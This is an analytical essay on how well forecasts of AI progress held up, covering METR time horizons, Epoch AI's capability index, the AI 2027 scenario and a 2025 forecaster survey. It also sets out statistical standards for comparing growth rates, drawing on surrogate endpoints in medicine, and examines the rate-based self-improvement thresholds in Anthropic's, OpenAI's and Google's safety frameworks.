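Trend lines published in 2025 underestimated progress on both main metrics. METR's seven-month doubling trend implied a time horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, but METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. A straight line fitted to ECI scores implied a best score of about 166, but the best model scored 174. Some forecasts for individual benchmarks were too high, and others were too low.

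These comparisons test predictive validity, some more strictly than others. A metric can continue its own trend for years without measuring anything useful. Predicting a system's result on one metric from its results on others is a stricter test because the metrics must have more in common than a trend over time.

### Guessing time horizons before METR publishes them

METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a new model, which gives others time to predict the result. In February 2026, one forecaster estimated the time horizons of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from benchmark scores that were already public.

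The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI and refitted it on ten tests of agentic work and hard reasoning. The forecaster then fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, much as Ho and colleagues had done for their conversion. The fit used only eight models, all from 2025, and gave more weight to the stronger ones.

The new models had few scores, three for OpenAI's Codex and four for Anthropic's Opus. They shared only one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on which Codex scored 65% and Opus 63%. The trend line predicted close to 8.7 hours for Codex, the average guess in a poll of the forecaster's Twitter followers. For Opus, it predicted far more than the poll's 7.9 hours, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, the hardest test in the index. The forecaster suspected that companies publish their more favorable scores, and settled on 8.25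 hours for Codex and 8.7 for Opus.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did very well on ARC-AGI-2. The refitted index rated that benchmark as easier than before and SWE-bench Pro as harder. Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had any new scores.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, after a correction in March, was 719 minutes, or about 12 hours. The poll was 34% below that estimate, and the forecaster's guess was 27% below it. Both fell inside METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but that interval is wide enough to include almost any serious guess. If horizons double every four months, it covers 15 months of progress. According to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), METR's Joel Becker thought one task more or less could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

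The guesses also did poorly at ranking the models. The poll and the refitted index had both put Codex first. In April, Lee described Opus 4.6 as the leader, with twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2. METR had measured Codex by then, so Codex must have come out below Opus.

Extrapolating from an earlier model's horizon and release date would have predicted Opus 4.6's horizon about as well as the benchmark scores did. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about 6 hours and came out two months before Opus 4.6. At one doubling every four months, two months of growth gives 8.5 hours, almost the same as the forecaster's 8.7. One model is too few to judge the method, but a conversion between metrics is useful for forecasting only if it beats this kind of simple extrapolation.

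In another comparison from the same period, time horizons calculated from WeirdML had been doubling about every five months, a rate similar to METR's, but they were almost four times as long as METR's horizons.

### The seven-month trend

When Kwa and colleagues published their trend in March 2025, the best model they had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of 59 minutes. The table projects forward from that point using two doubling times, their main estimate of seven months and the four months they thought might describe 2024.

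| System | Months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.7 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Best public model, November 2026 | about 20 | 7.1 hours | 31 hours | up to 27 hours |

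The seven-month doubling trend still looked reasonable in August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a third above the trend, well within the usual error for a single model. The people who had been wrong by then were those who expected faster growth. Greenblatt had thought a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an 8-hour horizon by that date, which would have required a doubling roughly every two months.

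By February 2026, even the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was well above the trend line, which doubled every seven months. Over the 20 months to November 2026, horizons doubled about every 4.2 months and reached 27 hours. At one doubling every seven months, they would have reached that level in December 2027, 13 months later.

The four-month line predicted later results much better, but in March 2025 it was the riskier choice because it relied on about a year of models, while the seven-month line relied on six years of data.

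The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the tasks changed. Newsroom America reported that METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The seven-month trend could have been right only if the new tasks overstate horizons almost fourfold. The clearest evidence against that is Opus 4.5, whose horizon was already twice what the trend implied when METR measured it on the original tasks in December 2025.

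The new tasks may instead understate recent horizons. The rise to 27 hours implies a doubling every 4.9 months if measured from Opus 4.5, or about every eight months if measured from Opus 4.6. Kinniment and colleagues, however, put the current doubling time at 3.6 months. These figures could differ because the new tasks gave lower readings than the old ones, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was too high, or both.

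This uncertainty makes it hard to judge a forecast that Cotra made in January 2026. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, a trend that implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours in case the faster recent growth continued, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after METR published its result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original median. Cotra may have overreacted in March to one noisy measurement, or the horizon may be much longer on the old scale than on the new, harder tasks.

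One forecast about the growth rate cannot be judged yet. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Doubling every 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

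### The straight line through the ECI

In late 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast that the best models would keep gaining 0.55 capability units a year and reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. One unit equals about 24 points on the scale Epoch AI now publishes, so the forecast is for a gain of 13 points a year, with a 95% interval of 11 to 16.

The line starts at GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025 and reaches 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, so the forecast was only 1.5 points too low after ten months. By November, the line reaches 166, or 170 at the fast end of the interval, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The line doesn't reach that score until June 2027. Over the 15 months, the best score rose by 19 points a year, about one and a half times the predicted rate.

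Changes to the index are too small to explain the miss. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI's new scoring method, introduced in November, moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average. They also found that Fable 5.2 scored above the steeper trend for reasoning models, which they calculated without GPT-6 Astra, but they caution that this is one data point.

Ho and colleagues checked what their straight-line method would have forecast in September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They describe that starting date as close to the most pessimistic possible, because reasoning models arrived that month and set every later record in their data.

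One high score doesn't show that the trend has changed. Ho and colleagues built a simple detector for accelerations and ran it on simulated data. It usually flagged a doubling of speed within two or three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% when the data were noisy.

The forecast for October 2028 could even turn out right. It corresponds to about 192 points on the index. To reach that on time, the index needs to gain only 9 points a year from now on. If the index keeps gaining 19 points a year, it will get there in late 2027.

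### Forecasts scored by speed

Most published scorecards count hits and misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *AI 2027 tracker* follows 53 predictions from the *AI 2027* scenario and rates 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. Readers can't tell from such counts whether a forecast missed its date because it assumed the wrong starting point or the wrong speed.

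The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of AI progress with the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*. It gives each measure a pace, where 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026, the overall pace was about 0.65.

The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The forecast looks much more accurate when graded on the final score, which was only 12% lower than predicted, than on the gain, which was 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted amount.

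The measured pace also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group originally published, which contained an error.

Progress was on pace with the central trajectory in February, but in November it appeared to be far short of the year-end forecast. The trajectory forecast an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's longest horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter as long, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is about 7 hours, or one-seventeenth of the forecast. The trajectory assumed that each doubling would come faster than the last, so being on pace early in the year was weak evidence that progress would stay on pace.

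Progress can also look slow because graders have changed their minds about the starting level. The group gave a pace of only 17% for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI software research. One of the graders said in a comment at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that the number was so low mostly because they had revised their view of the absolute level of uplift. They had compared their new estimate for February 2026 with their unrevised estimate for April 2025.

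Suppose forecasters estimate uplift at 1.20 and expect it to reach 1.50, but later decide that it was really 1.05 at the time and is now 1.25. Measured from the old starting point, uplift rose by 0.05 of the expected 0.30 rise, a pace of 17%. Measured from the corrected one, it rose by 0.20, a pace of 67%.

### Three methods that agreed

The AI Futures Project's later forecasts show that agreement between methods doesn't guarantee accuracy. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. In August, they used three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, to estimate when AI would be able to replace a leading company's software engineers.

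Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that all three methods gave similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. They also raised their estimate of the actual pace of events to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace.

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the assessment implied AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In August, Lifland's median date for automated software engineering had been January 2030. In November, all the forecasters expected a harder milestone, AI that could replace a company's human researchers, in 2027.

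The surprise is only as reliable as METR's estimate, and readers can't see most of the evidence for that estimate. If it is right, the three methods agreed on a date but shared an error, because the model behind them badly underestimated how soon AI would speed up its own development.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

The best-documented test is a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the year-end results. Most of the 421 forecasters were fairly new to AI research, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures, with starting scores that include OpenAI's o3.

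| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Result ÷ forecast | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 1.04 |

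The forecasters were nearly right on two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. The software result depends on the starting point. Some forecasters had seen an earlier best score of 55%, and measured from that score, the actual gain was 78% of the expected gain.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the forecasts' accuracy did little to settle which group was right about the longer term. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on how fast scores will rise but disagree on what the scores mean.

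The forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The error came almost equally from the starting level and the growth rate. The survey's starting figure was $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, so the old figure made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36. The forecasters also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold, which made the forecast too low by a further factor of 1.4.

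### Did order, level or rate fail most often?

The forecasts were wrong most often about the rate of progress. Eight of the forecasts above can be scored on rate: the seven-month trend, the ECI line, *AI 2027* as a whole and the survey's five benchmark forecasts. Six missed the actual rate by about a third or more. Four of those were too slow, and two, *AI 2027* and the survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, were too fast.

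Most of the errors in level came from errors in rate. A forecaster who extends a metric usually knows its current value, so the forecast's error grows only as fast as the predicted rate is wrong. Large errors in level arise when someone moves from one measure to another. For example, WeirdML's horizons and METR's differ fourfold, and Naam found even larger gaps between horizons inferred from the ECI and those inside OpenAI and Google.

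Forecasters have hardly tested whether they can predict how models will rank. Newer leading models kept beating older ones, as expected, and both the poll and the refitted index wrongly predicted the one close contest on record, between Opus 4.6 and Codex.

Rates often failed as forecasts, even though ErnestScribbler found METR's doubling times much more robust than its horizons, because that robustness concerns past growth. The seven-month doubling time was a sound average for 2019 to early 2025, but it failed as a forecast because horizons grew faster afterwards.

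## How much agreement does a forecast need?

The further away a forecast event is, the more closely two metrics must agree on growth rate to give similar dates. A constant gap between their values shifts every date by the same number of months, but a difference in growth rate shifts distant dates more than near ones. Two years of releases can be enough to detect a large difference in growth rates, but not to establish that two rates are nearly equal.

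### What a gap in level costs

Suppose a time horizon is now H hours and doubles every D months. It reaches a target of T hours after

months to target = D × log₂(T / H)

If a second metric has the same doubling time but gives values k times lower, its starting point is H / k, and it reaches the target later by

extra months = D × log₂ k

The target doesn't appear in the second formula, so the delay is the same for day-long tasks and year-long ones.

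| Gap in level (k) | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 33 | 18 months | 35 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 47 months |

Naam found a 33-fold gap between the horizon implied by an OpenAI model's ECI score and the horizon in the company's own records. If that gap stays constant, work inside OpenAI will reach any given task length about 18 months later than the ECI-based forecast.

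Uncertainty about a single system has a similar effect on a forecast. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends differ by a factor of 11, or 3.5 doublings, which is about a year of progress at the current rate.

### What a gap in growth rate costs

If two metrics start from the same value but have doubling times of D₁ and D₂, their dates differ by

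gap in months = (D₂ − D₁) × log₂(T / H)

This gap grows with every doubling still needed. The next table starts from 27 hours, METR's highest figure in November 2026, and counts a working month as 167 hours.

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
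| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months | 21 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months | 32 months |

Growth could plausibly return to the slower rate, as *METR Time Horizons* expects.

For targets less than 5.3 doublings away, or below about 1,100 hours, a 33-fold gap in level changes the forecast date more than the choice between doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months does. Beyond that point, the choice of doubling time matters more.

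The two gaps also compound. If the second metric starts k times lower and grows more slowly, it reaches the target later by

total gap = (D₂ − D₁) × log₂(T / H) + D₂ × log₂ k

If a second metric starts 33 times lower than the first and doubles every 7 months instead of every 3.6, it reaches a working month 44 months later than the first. The lower start alone would delay it by 18 months, and the slower growth alone by 9. The other 17 months arise because the second metric has to make up the 33-fold gap at the slower rate.

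### When does a tenfold error matter?

METR argued in 2025 that even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the date forecast from its trend would move by only about two years. With a doubling time of seven months, the shift is 7 × log₂ 10, or about 23 months. METR also found that using only models from 2024 and 2025 brought the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years, so the choice of growth rate mattered more than a tenfold error in the horizons.

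At 3.6 months per doubling, the same tenfold error shifts the forecast by only 12 months, but that is larger relative to the time remaining. In March 2025, a horizon of one working month was 7.4 doublings away, or more than four years at seven months per doubling. It is now about nine months away. If the true horizon is 2.7 hours instead of 27, the wait is 21 months. If it is 270 hours, AI passed the target two and a half months ago. A forecast that can't distinguish those cases is of little use to someone planning for next year.

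The argument also assumes that growth stays exponential. If the horizon instead rose by a steady 100 hours a year, it would go from 27 hours to 167 in 17 months. A metric ten times lower would start at 2.7 hours, gain 10 hours a year, and take more than 16 years to reach 167.

If each doubling comes faster than the last, errors in level shift the forecast date less, but the forecast depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shortens. METR notes that changing this one assumption can move the arrival of the first automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

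An error that changes over time can do more damage than a constant one because it distorts the growth rate, as the mistimed easy tasks in SWE-bench Verified did. Some kinds of work may have no horizon to correct. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should be a reasonable proxy for hours of work, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. If success doesn't fall as jobs get longer, we can't find a task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so k is undefined.

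Forecast targets such as "year-long tasks" are also hard to define. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR points out that different reasonable ways of extending its task set could therefore give quite different trends, so a forecast depends partly on which year-long tasks the forecaster means.

### How to test whether two metrics grow at the same rate

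Researchers should first put both metrics in a common unit, such as doublings of the time horizon. If one metric needs a conversion, they should fit that conversion to systems outside the period being tested. Otherwise, the fit itself can make the growth rates match, as it partly did for the ECI and METR's horizon.

They should then score the same systems on both metrics, under the same conditions, and subtract one result from the other:

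d = log₂(horizon on metric 1) − log₂(horizon on metric 2)

Finally, they should fit a line to these differences by release date, t in years:

d = a + δt + noise

The constant a is the gap between the metrics' starting levels, in doublings. The slope δ is the gap between their growth rates, in doublings per year. If δ is zero, the metrics grow equally fast, however large a is.

Using the same systems for both metrics makes the test more sensitive, because subtracting removes whatever makes a model score unusually well on both metrics for its release date.

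"No significant difference" doesn't establish equal growth, because a small or noisy study will rarely detect a difference. METR's comparison of test scores with maintainers' decisions had this problem, since its interval for the difference in growth included both zero and 20 percentage points a year.

Before they look at the data, researchers who want to show that two rates are close enough must choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter. They can conclude that the rates agree if the whole 90% confidence interval for δ lies inside that margin. Drug regulators use the same method for generic medicines, which pass if the 90% confidence interval for their absorption, relative to the original drug, lies between 80% and 125%.

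For AI, the acceptable difference between two metrics' growth rates can be based on how much error is acceptable in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster wants a predicted date to be no more than three months too early. Horizons now double every 3.6 months, or 3.33 times a year. For month-long tasks, the second metric can grow more slowly by up to 0.8 doublings a year. For year-long tasks, the limit is 0.4, because the difference has more time to build up.

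### What can two years of data show?

METR says that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly half a doubling. The standard error of a growth rate is

standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the scatter around the trend line and t̄ is the average release date. With 12 releases spread evenly over two years, the sum under the root is 4.7, so the standard error is 0.5 / 2.17, or 0.23 doublings a year.

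For two independent growth rates, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large as for one rate, or 0.33. The measured rates must differ by about 0.7 doublings a year for the difference to be statistically significant on a standard test. For the test to detect a difference 80% of the time, the true rates must differ by close to 1 doubling a year.

The test couldn't show whether METR's latest rate differs from the rate converted from the ECI, because doubling times of 3.6 and 4.3 months differ by only 0.54 doublings a year. It would easily distinguish 3.6 months from 7, a difference of 1.6 doublings a year.

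The true difference in speed between the two metrics could also be much larger than the estimate. If a study found a difference of 0.54, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 1.2. That interval includes zero, so the difference would not be statistically significant. But at the upper end, the slower metric would be doubling every 5.7 months and would reach year-long tasks 13 months after the faster one.

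The next table shows how other sets of data would affect the smallest detectable difference.

| Releases on each metric | Period | Systems | Smallest significant difference (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 years | Different | 0.7 |
| 24 | 2 years | Different | 0.5 |
| 12 | 2 years | Same, with correlated scatter | 0.4 |
| 12 | 4 years | Different | 0.3 |

The row for shared systems assumes that the scatter on the two metrics correlates at 0.7. Krakauer found that date-adjusted correlations among five older benchmarks averaged about 0.7, but the correlation could be lower for current systems. With this design, researchers could distinguish 3.6 months from 4.3. A longer period would help even more if growth were steady, but a four-year record would now include the apparent speed-up of 2024.

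Showing that two rates agree is harder. With separate systems, the 90% interval extends 0.56 doublings a year on either side of the estimate. This exceeds the 0.4 margin for year-long tasks, so the study couldn't show agreement even if it measured no difference. Testing the same systems narrows the interval to 0.32 on either side, but the measured difference would still have to be below about 0.08. For month-long tasks, the margin is 0.8, so a measured difference of up to about 0.5 would be small enough if the same systems were tested.

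Detecting acceleration requires the most data. If we divide the 12 releases at the midpoint and fit a separate line to each half, the change in growth rate must be at least about 2.1 doublings a year to be significant. A rise from one doubling every 7 months to one every 3.1 months would barely be significant. To show that two metrics disagree about acceleration, their changes in growth rate would have to differ by about 2.8 doublings a year.

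These calculations assume that the errors are independent. Errors that drift over time can create a difference in growth rate that confidence intervals calculated this way will not reflect.

### Why medicine has a stricter standard

To find out whether a treatment saves lives without waiting years, medical researchers often measure a substitute, called a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A good surrogate must do more than correlate with survival.

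Doctors learned this from two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. People who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. Of the 755 patients who took the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo.

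Patients with irregular heartbeats were at greater risk of dying, but reducing the irregular heartbeats didn't reduce deaths. In a 1996 paper, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets used this case to argue that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid substitute, or surrogate, for it. A surrogate can fail because it isn't on the causal path to the outcome, because the disease also affects the outcome through other paths, or because the treatment has effects that the surrogate doesn't capture.

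Marc Buyse and colleagues turned the requirement into a statistical test in 2000. They asked first whether the surrogate predicts the true outcome across patients, after allowing for their treatment. They then asked whether the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome across trials. For trial i, the second question uses the line

effect on true outcome = γ₀ + γ₁ × (effect on surrogate) + error

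The trial-level R² is the share of variation this line explains. In trials of treatments for ovarian cancer, time without the disease worsening was a good surrogate for survival, with an R² of about 0.9 both across trials and across patients. For an eye disease, the researchers compared treatment centres instead of trials. Sight after six months was a weaker surrogate for sight after a year, with an R² of about 0.7 across centres and 0.5 across patients.

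Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care set fixed cutoffs in 2011, which Buyse and colleagues had not done. It accepts a surrogate if the 95% interval for the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome lies entirely above 0.85, and rejects it if the interval lies entirely below 0.7. Otherwise, it allows a weaker conclusion based on the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that reliably predicts some effect on the true outcome.

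This standard requires many trials. If the measured correlation is 0.95, it takes about 15 trials for the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.85. If the correlation is 0.90, it takes about 85 trials.

### What would count as a trial for AI?

AI systems correspond to patients, test scores to the surrogate, and useful work to the true outcome. A correlation between test scores and useful work across systems corresponds to the patient-level test. This correlation helps us pick the better system, but we can't infer from it that whatever raised the test scores also improved the work.

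The closest equivalent of a trial would be a controlled change in how a developer builds a system. The developer could train two copies of one base model, one with extra reinforcement learning and one without, and give both the same tests and real assignments. People who didn't know which copy was which would judge the work on the assignments. The difference in test scores would be the effect of the extra training on the surrogate, and the difference in accepted work would be its effect on the true outcome.

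Researchers would need many such comparisons, covering larger base models, different training data, more computation per answer and better supporting software, because a test might track useful work when developers enlarge the base model but not when they train on similar tests. Fleming and DeMets similarly argued that a surrogate endpoint that works for one class of drug can fail for another.

Outsiders could approximate these trials by comparing how much each new version in a product line improves on tests with how much it improves in real work. This is weaker evidence because developers change many things between versions. Three developers with five upgrades each would supply 15 comparisons, the minimum needed if the correlation were as high as 0.95. METR's study of maintainers' decisions had four Claude models and therefore three upgrades, too few to calculate the usual confidence interval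 for a correlation.

Researchers could also calculate a surrogate threshold effect for AI. Suppose each 1-point gain in log-odds on a test predicted a gain of 0.5 in accepted work, and the prediction for a new upgrade had a margin of error of 0.8. Only a test gain above 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5) would then be good evidence of any improvement in the work.

A forecaster can work with two unequal gains. If useful work always improved half as fast as test scores, the tests would meet the trial-level standard perfectly, and the forecaster could halve the growth rate. Forecasting is difficult when the ratio between the gains changes unpredictably from one upgrade to the next.

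### Safety thresholds stated as rates of progress

Three leading AI companies have safety policies with thresholds based partly on how fast AI is improving. When progress crosses one of these thresholds, the policy calls for stronger precautions, so a disagreement between metrics could affect which precautions the company has to take.

Anthropic (2026) describes its threshold as AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026, it clarified that this means doubling the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. The later changes it lists, up to version 3.3 in May, don't alter that definition.

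An earlier version of the policy used effective training compute, which combines the amount of compute with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year meant roughly 1,000-fold growth. Effective compute is hard to estimate, but it has a natural unit, while overall capability has no agreed one. The ECI also has little reliable data from before 2023, where most of the baseline period falls.

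Whether progress has doubled can depend on the baseline. On the public ECI, the best models from any developer gained about 8 points a year before April 2024, and Anthropic's best models gained 12.9 a year from February 2024 to September 2025. Anthropic's best models have since gained between 18 and 24 points a year, depending on which model is used as the endpoint. That is more than twice the first rate but less than twice the second. METR's November assessment used the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, which is a stricter baseline than the average for 2018 to 2024.

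Anthropic tested its threshold in April in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a speed-up of 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold depending on the starting point, so the choice of starting point alone could put the result above or below 2. Most of the available benchmarks were also too easy for the new model, which made the model's score uncertain.

*Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the trend, or less than a month ahead. One release is therefore weak evidence about whether progress has sped up. The Opus 4.7 result doesn't rule out a speed-up, because a company's newest model isn't always meant to be its strongest.

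Even a precise growth rate wouldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the threshold also requires AI to have caused the acceleration. Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold. Staff said that people had made the main advances without much help from AI, although most of the evidence for this is confidential. In a survey, the productivity gain from Mythos Preview was about fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. The measured speed-up also reflects help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to its successors. In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.

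OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher rate. Its Critical threshold for self-improvement is met by either a superhuman AI researcher or a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months. OpenAI says it will then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

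A fivefold acceleration should be easier to detect than a twofold one. If horizons doubled every four to six months in 2024, a fivefold acceleration would mean doubling about every month. But *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months". OpenAI's example is also ambiguous. The company announced o3 about 14 weeks after releasing the first version of o1, and released o3 31 weeks after that version, so one-fifth of the interval is about three weeks or about six, depending on which o3 date is used.

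The essay proposes halting development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% horizon has passed two working months. This threshold depends on the length of the horizon, not on how fast it is growing, so nobody would have to agree on a baseline rate or on what caused the progress. At the current rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to two working months in 13 months. But METR has few tasks long enough to measure such a horizon, and a factor-of-two error in the measurement would move the date by nearly four months in either direction.

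OpenAI may already have changed its definition, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a first threshold for AI research that applies when AI has helped make progress "substantially" faster than historical rates. It gives no number for "substantially", so readers can't tell whether a 1.4-fold or a 1.9-fold acceleration would qualify. Google can use evidence about its own research, as well as test results, to decide whether the threshold has been met.

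Google also uses the rate of progress to decide how often to test its models, which requires much less precision. Between tests six months apart, horizons grow 3.2-fold if they double every 3.6 months and 1.8-fold if they double every 7 months. A company could plan for the faster rate without knowing which is correct, though it would do some unnecessary testing if the slower rate were right.

### What each claim requires

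The next table lists how much agreement each kind of claim needs. The tolerances for dates start from a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. Each tolerance applies only if the other quantity is exact, so a forecast with errors in both needs closer agreement.

| Claim | Agreement needed | Suitable standard |
|---|---|---|
| Model X is better than model Y | Same order | High rank correlation among systems released within a few months of each other |
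| AI will do month-long tasks by a given date, within 3 months | Level and growth rate | Horizons within a factor of 1.8, and doubling times within 1.1 months |
| AI will do year-long tasks by a given date, within 6 months | Level and growth rate | Horizons within a factor of 3.2, and doubling times within 1 month |
| AI is improving at a given speed | Growth rate in a common unit | 90% interval for the difference inside a margin set in advance |
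| Faster progress on tests means faster progress in real work | Gains on tests predict gains in work | Correlation across many upgrades, with a 95% interval above 0.85 |
| Progress has doubled in speed | Acceleration | Similar ratios of new speed to old on metrics built from separate tests |
| Anthropic's threshold: AI doubles the rate of progress | Acceleration, with a shared baseline | Ratio clearly above or below 2 for any reasonable break, plus separate evidence that AI was the cause |
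| OpenAI's threshold: a generational improvement in one-fifth of the 2024 time | Acceleration, sustained for several months | Ratio of at least 5, with fixed definitions of a generation and of the period |
| Google's threshold: progress substantially faster than historical rates | Acceleration, with a shared baseline | None until Google states a ratio, plus evidence that AI contributed |
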